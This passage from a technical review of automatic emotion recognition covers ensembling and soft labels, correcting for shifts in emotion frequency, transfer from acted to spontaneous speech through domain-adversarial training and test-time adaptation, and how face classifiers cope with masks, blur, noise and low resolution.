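3. They trained one linear layer to combine the 14 models' predictions, again on balanced samples. The layer learns how much weight to give each model for each emotion.
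4. They trained that layer six times with different random seeds and averaged the weights.

In the first two stages they also used MixUp, which blends the internal features of two clips and their labels in the same proportion. For example, mixing 70% of an angry clip with 30% of a neutral one gives a label of 0.7 anger and 0.3 neutral.

The trained layer in the third stage helped considerably. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.471 on the team's own test set, compared with 0.440 for the best single model and 0.439 for simple voting among all 14. Averaging the weights in the fourth stage added only 0.001, and it lowered the score from 0.468 to 0.445 when the team combined just the five best models, so this stage is hard to recommend.

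Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues removed or replaced one component at a time in four of the individual models to see what helped. The table gives the average macro-F1.

| Version | Macro-F1 | Loss compared with the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.421 | |
| Single labels instead of soft labels | 0.389 | 7.6% |
| Speech and text combined only at the end | 0.396 | 5.9% |
| No MixUp | 0.409 | 2.9% |
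| No prediction of valence, arousal and dominance | 0.412 | 2.1% |
| No balanced second stage | 0.416 | 1.2% |

Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues report that using single labels lowered the score by 8.23%, but they divided the drop by the lower score instead of the full version's score. Either way, soft labels made the largest difference. Their benefit ranged from 0.003 for one model to 0.050 for another.

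It is also uncertain why soft labels help. They let the team train on about 20,000 clips without a winning emotion, which single-label training normally excludes, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. Training with soft labels on only the clips that have a winning emotion would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the extra data.

The balanced second stage contributed little, perhaps because the first stage already gave rare emotions extra weight. One of the four models did slightly better without the second stage.

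### Correcting for a different mix of emotions

Developers can also deal with a prior shift after training, with the same correction as in the complaints-line example. For emotion y and recording x, it is

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) × p_new(y) / p_old(y).

The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to sum to 1. The correction can be large. Fear is the label of 794 of the 169,190 training turns in MSP-Podcast 2.0 (0.47%), but of 12.5% of the balanced test set. Suppose a classifier gives a test clip probabilities of 60% for neutral, 30% for sadness and 10% for fear.

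| Emotion | Before | Share of training set | Share of test set | Multiply by | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 30.2% | 12.5% | 0.41 | 7.6% |
| Sadness | 30% | 10.8% | 12.5% | 1.16 | 10.7% |
| Fear | 10% | 0.47% | 12.5% | 26.6 | 81.7% |

The answer changes from neutral to fear. (The training shares count all turns, including those without a winning emotion. Leaving those out would change all three multipliers by the same factor, which the rescaling cancels.)

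The correction assumes that the only change is in how often each emotion occurs, and that the developer knows the new rates. Fearful clips in the test set, for example, must sound like those in the training set. This is doubtful even within MSP-Podcast, because annotators agreed more on the balanced test set, so its clips may be clearer examples of each emotion.

This correction also needs accurate original probabilities. If the only choices are neutral and fear, it changes the answer to "fear" for any clip where the classifier originally gave fear more than about 1.5%. A classifier that gives 2% when the true probability is 1% would therefore wrongly change its answer from neutral to fear.

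Class weights and balanced sampling complicate the calculation because they already change the frequencies that the classifier learns. A classifier trained on equal numbers of each emotion needs no correction for a balanced test set, and correcting it with the frequencies from before balancing would adjust for the imbalance twice.

Such a classifier needs the opposite correction for everyday speech. In the podcast speech that Busso and colleagues collected without emotion models, 45.8% of turns are neutral and 0.78% are fearful. If a classifier trained on balanced data assigns one of these turns a 50% probability of being neutral and a 50% probability of being fearful, correcting for these frequencies lowers the probability of fear to less than 2%.

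## Training a classifier to carry over from posed to spontaneous behaviour

A frequency correction rescales a classifier's scores but does not change its features. If a classifier trained on actors cannot distinguish quiet anger from boredom, rescaling will not fix that, so the builder has to change the training. Collecting spontaneous recordings is the most dependable option and the most expensive. Adapting a finished classifier while it runs takes few resources, but it brought almost no improvement in the first systematic test on speech.

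Most of the experiments use speech. In several, the improvised scenes in IEMOCAP count as natural or spontaneous, although the speakers are actors playing a part. A gain on those scenes may not carry over to people who are not acting.

### Collecting spontaneous recordings

*Domain Adversarial for Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (Abdelwahab and Busso, 2018) compares a network trained on 8,084 labelled podcast clips from an early version of MSP-Podcast with one trained on the acted corpus IEMOCAP. Both were tested on podcast clips from other speakers. Podcast training gave a CCC of 0.78 for arousal and 0.70 for dominance, while IEMOCAP training gave 0.45 and 0.39. The gap was smaller for valence, at 0.29 and 0.20, because neither network predicted it well. Microphones and speakers also differ between the two corpora, so acting doesn't explain the whole gap.

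Labelling takes a lot of work. According to *MATER* (2025), the training set for the 2025 speech competition has 84,260 clips from 2,112 speakers. At five annotators per clip, that is more than 420,000 judgements.

Fine-tuning a model already trained on similar speech may take far less data. In *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, Halmai and Gosztolya trained a WavLM model on about 100 hours of English podcasts and then fine-tuned it on small amounts of Taiwanese Mandarin. With 10 hours of Mandarin (4,873 clips), its CCC for arousal was 0.548, almost the same as the 0.554 for a model trained only on 100 hours of Mandarin. Valence needed 20 hours to reach a similar match. Two hours were roughly enough for arousal and dominance, but the dominance result means little because the 100-hour Mandarin model had a CCC of only 0.09.

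Both corpora contain spontaneous speech, so the model had to handle a new language but not a change from acted to spontaneous behaviour. The figures are a reasonable first guess for a budget, but I would not treat them as guaranteed. A builder can check them by labelling two hours, then five, and seeing whether the score still rises.

### Pooling posed and spontaneous datasets

Many builders have posed data and want to add it to whatever spontaneous data they can get. Milner and colleagues tried this in *A Cross-Corpus Study on Speech Emotion Recognition*, using four English corpora of adult speech: eNTERFACE and RAVDESS (posed), IEMOCAP (which they call elicited) and MOSEI (YouTube videos, which they treat as natural).

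For each emotion, their class-balanced score averages the share of clips with that emotion that the classifier detects and the share of clips without it that the classifier correctly leaves out. Guessing gives a score of 50%.

| Training data | MOSEI | IEMOCAP | eNTERFACE | RAVDESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same corpus | 52.8% | 64.1% | 92.0% | 75.0% |
| Best single other corpus | 49.4% | 56.3% | 61.2% | 56.2% |
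| The three other corpora | 48.1% | 58.0% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| The three others, then fine-tuning on the same corpus | 55.5% | 67.1% | 84.8% | 73.2% |
| All four pooled | 55.0% | 64.2% | 81.6% | 75.0% |
| All four, with domain-adversarial training | 55.6% | 64.9% | 79.6% | 76.8% |

Direct transfer to natural speech failed, and classifiers trained only on other corpora all scored below 50% on MOSEI. Pooling and fine-tuning both beat training on MOSEI alone, which Milner and colleagues take as evidence that acted speech can help with natural speech. However, the gain is under three points, and the best score is only about six points above guessing. Fine-tuning also lowered plain accuracy on MOSEI, which counts every yes-or-no decision equally, from 74.5% to 69.3%. Pooling lowered the score on eNTERFACE by ten points, perhaps because its speakers all say the same few sentences, which a classifier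 trained only on eNTERFACE can learn.

*Improving speech emotion recognition with data expression aware multi-task learning* (Kumawat and Routray, 2023) reports a less encouraging result on IEMOCAP, where scripted and improvised scenes share the same actors and microphones. On improvised test clips, accuracy was 58.9% after training on improvised speech, 50.3% after training on scripted speech and 54.7% after training on both. Combining the two nearly doubled the data, from 2,212 clips to 4,290, but accuracy was four points lower than with improvised speech alone.

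Differences in how often each emotion occurs may explain part of that loss. Anger makes up 32% of the scripted training clips and 12% of the improvised ones, but only 4% of the improvised test clips, so training on the scripted clips biases the classifier towards anger. Reweighting the pooled data might reduce the loss. The test had only two speakers, so the exact numbers could easily change with two others.

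### Predicting naturalness as a second task

Pooling asks one set of features to serve both kinds of speech without any information about which is which. Kim, Englebienne and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Speech Emotion Recognition "in the wild"*, supplied that information during training. Their network predicted the emotion, the speaker's gender and whether the speech was natural or acted, all from the same shared layers. They minimised

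total loss = emotion loss + 0.1 × gender loss + 0.1 × naturalness loss,

and discarded the two extra outputs after training, so the finished classifier needs no extra labels.

Each of five corpora served in turn as the test set for networks trained on the others, with the scripted and improvised parts of IEMOCAP counted as separate corpora. The test sets of natural speech were FAU Aibo, which contains children's speech, and the improvised part of IEMOCAP. The table gives average macro recall for two kinds of network, one that reads short windows of sound separately and an LSTM, which models their order.

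| Extra tasks | Natural, windows | Natural, LSTM | Acted, windows | Acted, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 40.5% | 32.0% | 30.3% |
| Gender | 31.9% | 36.7% | 33.7% | 34.9% |
| Naturalness | 44.5% | 39.5% | 31.2% | 29.8% |
| Both | 41.6% | 41.8% | 39.0% | 37.7% |

Using the naturalness task alone raised the score on natural speech by 11 points for one network and lowered it by one point for the other. Using both tasks was more reliable.

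The network probably didn't learn much about naturalness itself. When the improvised scenes were the test set, the only natural speech left for training came from the Aibo children, so the network could solve the naturalness task by telling children from adults. The training data also included scripted scenes by the same ten actors who performed the improvised ones.

Kumawat and Routray tested this suspicion. A network distinguished scripted speech from improvised or spontaneous speech 98% of the time when the two came from different corpora, but 89% of the time when both came from IEMOCAP. The nine-point gap presumably comes from differences in language, microphones and speakers between corpora. The researchers therefore trained this second task within one corpus at a time, using features from wav2vec 2.0, a self-supervised speech model. Macro recall rose from 68.8% to 72.8% on IEMOCAP and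 from 48.5% to 53.9% on BAUM-1, a Turkish corpus with acted and spontaneous speech. Recall for anger rose most, from 69% to 81% on IEMOCAP, while recall for neutral speech fell by almost three points. These scores combine both kinds of speech, so they don't show how much recall improved on spontaneous speech alone.

The method takes little extra work if each clip is already labelled with how it was recorded. Kumawat and Routray gave the second task a weight of 0.1 and raised it by 0.05 after each pass through the data, lowering the emotion task's weight by the same amount. This schedule needs a cap, because the emotion task's weight would otherwise reach zero after 18 passes.

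### Normalising by corpus or speaker

Normalisation removes constant differences between recordings before the classifier sees them. For each acoustic feature, software computes

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over one corpus or one speaker. A microphone that makes everyone sound 10 dB louder raises x and μ equally, so z stays the same. The step needs no labels, only enough unlabelled recordings to estimate the mean.

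Abdelwahab and Busso normalised each corpus separately. They estimated μ and σ from the middle 90% of the values, to keep outliers from distorting them, and set any normalised value beyond 10 standard deviations to zero. They did this in every experiment, so we can't tell from their scores how much it helped. The organisers of the 2009 competition reported a gain on FAU Aibo, but they balanced the classes at the same time, so we can't isolate the effect of normalisation there either.

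Normalising by speaker is riskier because it can remove the emotion. Suppose a man speaks at 60 dB when calm and 70 dB when angry. If half of his recordings are angry, the mean is 65 dB, and anger still stands out after the mean is subtracted. If he is angry in every recording, the mean is 70 dB and all his clips are near zero, as they would be if he had been calm throughout. A call centre that normalises each caller over a single call would have this problem with its angriest customers. Estimating the mean from earlier calls would avoid it.

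Using a pretrained speech model such as wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT already involves some normalisation. Each waveform is scaled to a mean of zero and a variance of one before it enters the model, which removes the recording's overall loudness.

### Fine-tuning a large pretrained model

In *Dawn of the Transformer Era in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Wagner, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned several versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on 62 hours of podcast speech. The largest improvement was in valence, which earlier systems had predicted poorly from sound. Their best all-round model had a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.635 for valence, compared with 0.377 for an earlier system without this kind of pretraining. Scores for arousal and dominance hardly changed.

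Much of the gain on valence came from the words. Wagner and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read out transcripts of the test clips, which kept the words but removed the speaker's tone. The models that predicted valence best on the real clips also did best on the synthetic ones. When the researchers froze the pretrained layers and trained only the output layers, performance on the synthetic clips fell almost to zero. Adding separate text features did not improve the two best models, presumably because they were already using the words.

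The model's lower score on a synthetic voice can't be used to calculate what percentage of its original score came from tone, because some of the drop may come from the audio being unfamiliar. But a model that relies on the speaker's words is still likely to rate "I loved it" as positive when the speaker is being sarcastic.

The reliance on words also limits how useful posed data is for training. Emo-DB's fixed sentences carry no information about the label, so fine-tuning on them does not train a model to use words. In eNTERFACE each sentence belongs to one emotion, so a model can learn to recognise the sentences, which is of little help on other data.

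Wagner and colleagues also tested the podcast-trained model on IEMOCAP without further training. Its CCC fell from 0.745 to 0.663 for arousal and from 0.635 to 0.448 for valence. An older kind of network, trained from scratch, lost a third of its CCC for arousal, so the pretrained model carried over much better. However, this test goes from spontaneous to posed speech, and most developers need the opposite.

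Fine-tuning all the transformer layers worked better than freezing them in every comparison. The large models have 317 million parameters, but training took only five passes through the data. Wagner and colleagues also removed half of the 24 transformer layers without losing accuracy. For speech, fine-tuning one of these models seems the best place to start, whatever data the builder has.

### Domain-adversarial training

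Domain-adversarial training uses unlabelled spontaneous recordings, which are much cheaper than labelled ones. It tries to make the features of posed and spontaneous clips indistinguishable, in the hope that an emotion classifier trained on the posed features will then work on both. Abdelwahab and Busso applied it to speech emotion with the objective

E = mean emotion loss − λ × (mean domain loss on posed clips + mean domain loss on spontaneous clips).

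The domain loss measures how badly a second classifier, the domain classifier, predicts which collection a clip came from. The shared layers and the emotion layers minimise E, while the domain classifier maximises it. One training step works like this:

1. The software draws equal numbers of labelled posed clips and unlabelled spontaneous clips.
2. The shared layers turn every clip into features. The emotion layers predict scores for the posed clips, and the domain classifier predicts the source of all of them.
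3. The domain classifier updates its own weights in the ordinary way, which makes it better at separating the two collections.
4. Its gradient also travels back towards the shared layers, through a gradient reversal layer. This layer does nothing on the way forward but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back.
5. The shared layers add the reversed gradient to the gradient from the emotion loss and take a normal step downhill. They therefore move towards features that predict emotion well and the source badly.

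Suppose one shared weight responds to the silence of a recording studio. Its gradient is 0.3 for the emotion loss and −0.5 for the domain loss, so a larger weight would make emotion prediction worse but help identify the studio. Adding the gradients gives −0.2, and the weight would grow because training moves against the gradient. Reversing the domain gradient with λ = 1 changes the sum to 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so the weight shrinks.

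Abdelwahab and Busso kept λ at zero for the first ten of 100 passes and then raised it gradually to 1. Their posed data came from IEMOCAP and MSP-IMPROV, a similar corpus of improvising actors, and their spontaneous data came from podcasts. The table gives the CCC on podcast clips, without and with adversarial training, averaged over 20 runs.

| Labelled training data | Arousal | Valence | Dominance |
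|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 0.452 → 0.489 | 0.198 → 0.215 | 0.393 → 0.401 |
| MSP-IMPROV | 0.267 → 0.381 | 0.122 → 0.161 | 0.368 → 0.456 |
| Both | 0.386 → 0.499 | 0.201 → 0.294 | 0.418 → 0.499 |
| Podcasts, for comparison | 0.776 | 0.294 | 0.697 |

When the model was trained on both posed corpora, adversarial training closed about 29% of the gap to podcast training for arousal and dominance. It closed the whole gap for valence, but only because podcast training worked so poorly for valence. Adversarial training also made pooling the corpora less likely to hurt performance. Adding MSP-IMPROV to IEMOCAP lowered the CCC for arousal without adversarial training, but raised it slightly when adversarial training was used.

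Some of the improvement is smaller than it seems. With IEMOCAP alone, the ordinary correlation for arousal fell from 0.515 to 0.503 and the average error grew, so the CCC rose because the predictions matched the labels better in offset or spread, not because they ranked the clips better. The researchers also used some target labels, in the form of 1,860 labelled podcast clips, to choose the number of shared layers.

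Milner and colleagues got much smaller gains. Their adversarial model, trained with emotion labels for all four corpora, scored 0.6 points higher than plain pooling on MOSEI but two points lower on eNTERFACE. The reversed gradient had little influence because its best weight, λ, was only 0.007.

Predicting naturalness as a second task also helped, even though it pushes the shared features the other way, towards keeping the difference between posed and spontaneous speech. Perhaps any reasonable second task keeps a network from overfitting a small corpus. A builder could test this by comparing both methods on the same data, along with a second task unrelated to recording style.

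### When alignment mixes up emotions

Aligning the features can do harm when the emotions occur at different rates in the two collections. Angry clips make up 20% of the four-emotion version of IEMOCAP, but only 3.6% of the podcast speech that Busso and colleagues collected without emotion models. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both collections, and the classifier makes no mistakes on IEMOCAP, it will also label 20% of the podcast clips angry. Even with more training on the same objective, at least 16% of all podcast clips will then be wrongly labelled angry, and more than four in five "angry" labels will be wrong.

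Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a general version for any method that aligns features this way in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019). *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates the result. If the alignment is perfect and the classifier makes no errors on the original data, its error on the new data is at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the two sets of class frequencies. The same applies to arousal scores. If the podcast speakers are calmer on average than the actors, a perfectly aligned model will still predict the same average arousal for both.

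Alignment can fail even when each emotion is equally frequent in both collections. Zhao and colleagues give an example with a single feature, adapted here to emotions. Posed clips have values from −1 to 0, and the angry ones are in the upper half. Spontaneous clips have values from 1 to 2, and the angry ones are in the lower half. A simple rule, "angry between −0.5 and 1.5", classifies every clip correctly. If alignment adds 1 to the posed values and subtracts 1 from the spontaneous ones, both run from 0 to 1, with posed anger above 0.5 and spontaneous anger below it. A classifier that is perfect on posed clips is then wrong about every spontaneous clip, although the domain classifier can no longer tell the collections apart. *DIRL* (2020), a paper on robot learning, calls this cross-label matching.

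The damage may appear only after some training. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes digit-image experiments in which accuracy on the new data rose quickly and then declined, even as accuracy on the original data kept improving. The decline was clearer when class frequencies differed more between the two datasets. A builder therefore needs some labelled spontaneous clips to know when to stop training. The builder should also resample the posed data to match the expected emotion frequencies before alignment. Neither step prevents alignment from swapping emotions, so the labelled clips should include every emotion that matters.

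### Adapting at test time without labels

Sometimes the developer has neither the original training data nor labels from the new setting, often for privacy reasons. Test-time adaptation adjusts the trained classifier using only the new recordings it receives. *Test Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Dong, Jia and Dang, 2026) compared 11 methods of three kinds.

- **Entropy minimisation** changes some of the weights to make the predictions more confident, by lowering −Σ p log p for each clip.
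- **Pseudo-labelling** uses a slowly changing copy of the model to label the new clips, then trains the main model on those labels.
- **Methods without backpropagation** leave the weights of the main network alone. One of them, T3A, averages the features of the clips that the classifier labels most confidently as angry and uses that average as the new reference point for anger. LAME adjusts the predictions so that clips with similar features get similar answers.

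A wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on IEMOCAP's scripted scenes classified 51.3% of the improvised ones correctly, with four emotions to choose from. With adaptation, accuracy ranged from 46.1% for the worst method to 51.5% for the best. Pretraining therefore wasn't enough to make the model carry over well from scripted to improvised speech, and adaptation did little to improve this.

Entropy minimisation pushes a classifier towards a more confident answer even when its uncertainty is accurate. Scores of 55% for neutral and 45% for sadness may correctly describe a mildly sad person and match how annotators would vote, but the method would push the answer towards neutral. Dong, Jia and Dang also suspect that acted and natural speech differ in too many ways at once, whereas these methods work best on uniform changes such as the same blur on every image. Their test may not be typical of posed and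 spontaneous speech, since they describe IEMOCAP's scripted emotions as subtler than the improvised ones.

Results were better when classifiers moved between corpora, though not consistently. T3A raised accuracy on RAVDESS from 37.8% to 43.8%, but on IEMOCAP only from 50.0% to 50.2%. LAME, one of the two best methods for improvised speech, lowered accuracy on RAVDESS to 28.7%. Without labels, a builder can't tell whether a method has helped or hurt. *EMO-TTA* (2025) describes a variant for models that link audio and text, which updates its statistics for each emotion as clips arrive. It weights the clips by the model's own uncertain predictions, which at least avoids forcing each one into a single class.

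### Moving between collections of face images

Recent tests on faces mostly involve training a classifier on one collection of web images or film stills and testing it on another. They measure how well the classifier performs on a new dataset, which is a different problem from a change from posed to spontaneous behaviour and easier to test.

Jamróz and colleagues trained three classifiers on each of three sets of web images, AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW, and tested every version on all three sets. The table shows their average results.

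| Classifier | Accuracy, same collection | Accuracy, other collections | Macro-F1, same collection | Macro-F1, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POSTER++ | 77% | 58% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| DAN | 66% | 50% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| DMUE | 69% | 53% | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The worst case was DAN trained on RAF-DB, which had 76% accuracy on RAF-DB and 37% on ExpW. Training on more images did not reliably help. Jamróz and colleagues used about 292,000 images from AffectNet and 92,000 from ExpW, but the classifiers trained on ExpW did at least as well on RAF-DB as those trained on AffectNet.

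Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition*, built a different kind of classifier from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures with the help of a caption. To classify a face, the software adds noise to the image, and the model predicts that noise once for each emotion, using a caption such as "a photo of a happy facial expression". The software then chooses the emotion whose caption gives the smallest prediction error.

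Without further training, this method classified RAF-DB's seven expressions with only 26% accuracy. Dong, Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the noise well when given the right caption and worse when given a wrong one. The required gap between the two was larger for more difficult images. They trained on the basic part of RAF-DB and tested on FER2013Plus and SFEW 2.0, a set of film stills.

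| Classifier, trained on RAF-DB | RAF-DB | SFEW 2.0 | FER2013Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| APViT | 92.0% | 51.8% | 72.7% |
| POSTER | 92.1% | 45.0% | 63.5% |
| POSTER++ | 92.2% | 48.9% | 66.5% |
| Diffusion, ordinary fine-tuning | 83.7% | 48.2% | 65.0% |
| Diffusion, with the adaptive margin | 90.1% | 52.1% | 78.4% |

The gain over APViT is substantial on FER2013Plus, at almost six points, but on SFEW it amounts to one more correctly classified image out of 436.

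Much of the drop of about 40 points on SFEW seems to come from the difficulty of the images. When trained on SFEW itself, POSTER++ reached 57.6% and the diffusion classifier 56.2%, only nine and four points better than after training on RAF-DB. SFEW has just 958 training images, so a larger set of film stills might widen that difference. Comparison with a classifier trained on the target dataset is a useful check in any cross-dataset test, because without it a hard test set looks like a failure to generalise.

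The diffusion classifier is slow, taking 143 milliseconds per image with ten noise levels, compared with 5 milliseconds for POSTER++. The scores in the table are for 100 noise levels. Using a single noise level takes 30 milliseconds and lowers accuracy on RAF-DB by about one percentage point, which would be acceptable for live video.

Neither study tested on spontaneous faces alone. SFEW shows actors, and RAF-DB and AffectNet mix posed and spontaneous pictures. Finding out whether the diffusion classifier correctly classifies a frightened smile would require testing it on a dataset of spontaneous expressions such as BP4D.

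### General-purpose multimodal models

General-purpose models that accept images or sound might avoid the problem, since they were trained on far more varied material than any emotion dataset contains. Researchers have begun to test this. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) benchmarked 20 models on facial expression recognition, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both now have successors.

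For speech, *VoxEmo* (2026) tested two models on 35 corpora in 15 languages. When the models had not been trained on the task, their results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and which prompts worked depended on whether the speech was acted or natural. A developer who chooses a prompt using posed clips may choose one that works poorly on customers' natural speech. The models' answers also reflected some of the disagreement among human annotators, although the two models differed sharply in this. Both use the same audio encoder, so other designs might behave differently.

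*Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) uses two acted corpora, eNTERFACE and dialogue from the television series *Friends*, and one spontaneous corpus, MOSEI. The MOSEI speakers give opinions and often say outright what they feel, so a model could do well from the words alone. The evaluation also leaves out MOSEI's neutral clips, so it doesn't measure how often a model wrongly reports emotion in neutral spontaneous speech.

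It is therefore still uncertain whether these models narrow the gap. A model may score higher on spontaneous clips from one corpus than on acted clips from another because the words, the prompt or the mix of emotions differ. Cong and colleagues recorded the same people posing and telling true stories, so their recordings would provide a better test. Their observers had no sound, and a model tested in the same way could not rely on the words.

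## Handling blurred, dark, turned and covered faces

Better training data cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 167 studies, lists the usual obstacles outside the laboratory: extreme head angles, uneven light, motion blur, low resolution, and hair, glasses, masks or hands over the face.

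### Which step fails first

An error at any step, from finding the face to combining video frames, carries over to later steps. The table is based on how these steps work rather than on a single experiment that measured them all.

| Damage | What usually fails first | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | Features, then detection of very small faces | Small movements, such as tightened lids or a slight smile |
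| Motion blur | Landmarks along the direction of movement | Edges of the lips, lids and brows |
| Sensor noise | Features | Skin folds, such as those of a wrinkled nose |
| Poor light | Detection | Whatever lies in shadow, often the eyes |
| Heavy compression | Features | Fine skin texture |
| Head rotation | Alignment | The far side of the face |
| Mask, hand or dark glasses | Landmarks in the covered area | Action units in the covered area |

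Low resolution makes slight expressions harder to detect. Suppose a slight smile raises the lip corners by 4 pixels in a face 100 pixels wide. At an eighth of the resolution, the face is about 12 pixels wide and the lip corners move by half a pixel. Enlarging the image afterwards adds pixels but no information about the smile.

Misplaced landmarks make alignment less accurate. *FAHCD-Net* (2026) reports that five earlier landmark detectors had average errors of 2.5% to 3.0% of the distance between the eyes on ordinary photographs in the 300W collection, and 4.3% to 5.2% on challenging ones. If the eyes are 40 pixels apart, a 5% error is 2 pixels, which is half the movement in the slight smile.

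Software can correct a sideways tilt by rotating the image, but it cannot correct a turned head that way. If the face were flat, a 30-degree turn would shrink its apparent width to 87%, so a smile that widens the mouth by 15% would look no wider than a resting mouth seen from the front. In the 14-database study by Krumhuber et al., FACET was less accurate when people tilted their heads or moved them from place to place, and slightly more accurate when the head rotated a little during the video. The paper prints identical coefficients for tilt and movement, which may be a copying mistake, so I would rely on the direction of the two effects, not their size.

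### What masks and dark glasses hide

Krumhuber et al. also identified the action units that best predicted each emotion. Comparing these with the part of the face that a covering hides gives a rough idea of which emotions a classifier will confuse.

| Emotion | Strongest cues | Visible above a mask | Visible around dark glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Raised cheeks (AU6), raised lip corners (AU12) | AU6 | AU12 |
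| Disgust | Wrinkled nose (AU9), raised upper lip (AU10) | Little | AU10, part of AU9 |
| Anger | Lowered brows (AU4), tightened lids (AU7), tightened lips (AU23) | AU4, AU7 | AU23, perhaps AU4 |
| Surprise | Raised outer brows (AU2), dropped jaw (AU26) | AU2 | AU26, perhaps AU2 |
| Sadness | Raised inner brows (AU1), lowered lip corners (AU15) | AU1 | AU15, perhaps AU1 |
| Fear | Raised upper lids (AU5), stretched lips (AU20) | AU5 | AU20 |

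Masks impair the recognition of disgust the most. In *Masked emotions*, observers mistook disgust for anger in almost 40% of cases when the face was masked, compared with 2% when it was not. In *How facial masks alter the interaction of gaze direction, head orientation*, recognition fell by about 30% for sadness and 15% for anger. Neutral faces became slightly easier to recognise, perhaps because observers had less to overinterpret.

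Two papers seem to disagree about how well classifiers recognise happiness on masked faces. *Automatic facial emotion recognition at the COVID-19 pandemic time* reports that a classifier was only about 10% less accurate on masked faces and did best on positive emotions, which it could recognise from the eyes. *Emotion Recognition for Partial Faces Using a Feature Vector Technique* predicts that masked happiness will be very hard to tell from fear and sadness. Both may be right, but about different kinds of smile. A broad smile raises the cheeks, which stay visible, while a mask completely hides an ordinary, polite smile. If so, a test that used mostly broad smiles would understate how much accuracy classifiers lose on polite ones.

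Many experiments paste a drawn mask onto an existing photograph. *Masked Face Emotion Recognition Based on Facial Landmarks and Deep Learning Approaches* warns that this can skew the results, because a real mask rises with a big smile and stretches when the mouth opens, and a pasted mask removes these clues. People may also change how they express emotion when they know their mouth is hidden.

Some action-unit detectors still report movements in the hidden half of a face. *Facial Action Unit Detection Using Attention and Relation Learning* (2018) tested this on BP4D by covering half of each face. Detection worked best with only the lower half visible. The detector had learned which action units tend to occur together, so it could estimate a hidden one from a visible one. Such an estimate is a guess and should not count as an observation, since raised cheeks, for example, often go with a smile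 but also go with a wince.

### Graded tests of noise, blur and low resolution

Dong, Yang and colleagues trained every classifier on undamaged images, then tested them on RAF-DB images with increasing amounts of noise and blur. The noise level is the standard deviation of the random value added to each pixel, and the blur level is the width in pixels of the Gaussian filter. The table includes two versions of their diffusion classifier, one that sets its adaptive margin using the correct emotion caption and one that sets it using a general caption, "a photo of a facial expression".

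| Accuracy on RAF-DB | Clean | Noise 20 | Noise 50 | Blur 2 | Blur 5 | Blur 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APViT | 92.0% | 87.7% | 70.7% | 78.9% | 42.4% | 38.6% |
| POSTER | 92.1% | 87.2% | 46.2% | 90.7% | 82.2% | 78.1% |
| POSTER++ | 92.2% | 85.7% | 35.7% | 90.4% | 81.1% | 78.1% |
| Diffusion, correct caption | 90.1% | 88.5% | 84.2% | 87.7% | 78.7% | 76.5% |
| Diffusion, general caption | 89.1% | 87.9% | 80.4% | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

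The three ordinary classifiers score within 0.3 points of one another on clean images, so a clean benchmark doesn't show how differently they handle damaged ones. APViT handles noise far better than POSTER++ but loses more than half its accuracy under blur that lowers POSTER++'s accuracy by 11 points. A developer who tested only one kind of damage could easily pick the wrong model.

The diffusion classifier has a large advantage on noisy images but only a small one on blurred images. With the correct caption, it loses 6 points at the highest noise level, compared with 21 for APViT, but it gives up about 2 points on clean images. This version also does worse than POSTER at every blur level. Only the version with a general caption beats POSTER under heavy blur, by less than 2 points.

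The blur levels near the top of the scale also differ little. The filter covers only 15 × 15 pixels, so at widths of 10 and 15 it nearly becomes a plain average of the pixels in that square. POSTER's accuracy falls by only 0.6 points between those two levels, but this is little evidence of how it would handle stronger blur.

*STAR-FER* (Wu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested a standard image network, ResNet-18, on FERPlus images with the resolution reduced by 2 to 8 times. Accuracy fell only slightly between 2 times (85.7%) and 4 times (84.0%), then dropped to 72.5% at 8 times. Macro-F1 fell further, from 0.76 to 0.58, which suggests that performance fell most on the rarer emotions.

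Good tests of lighting and compression at several levels of severity are easier to find for related tasks than for emotion recognition. *OODFace* (2024) tested how well 19 models identified people in degraded photographs. At the highest severity on one test set, accuracy ranged from 76% to 95% with altered brightness, 77% to 94% with JPEG compression, 64% to 77% with motion blur, 55% to 61% with an out-of-focus image and 52% to 74% with Gaussian noise. Compression may hurt emotion classifiers more than these results suggest, because it can remove details such as the faint fold beside the nose while leaving the person identifiable.

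*Beyond aggregate scores* (2026) tested models that decide whether a driver's eyes are open or closed. Macro-F1 stayed between 0.93 and 0.98 under severe brightness changes and between 0.87 and 0.93 under severe blur. But mild noise made two of the models label every open eye as closed, which in a car would make an awake driver appear to be asleep. Images taken in dim light are usually noisy, so a test that only darkens the image probably overestimates how well the models would work at night.

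### Training on damaged copies

The simplest remedy is to degrade the training images but keep their labels. On each pass through the images, the software might blur one face, darken another and draw a bar across a third, so that the network cannot depend on any one detail.

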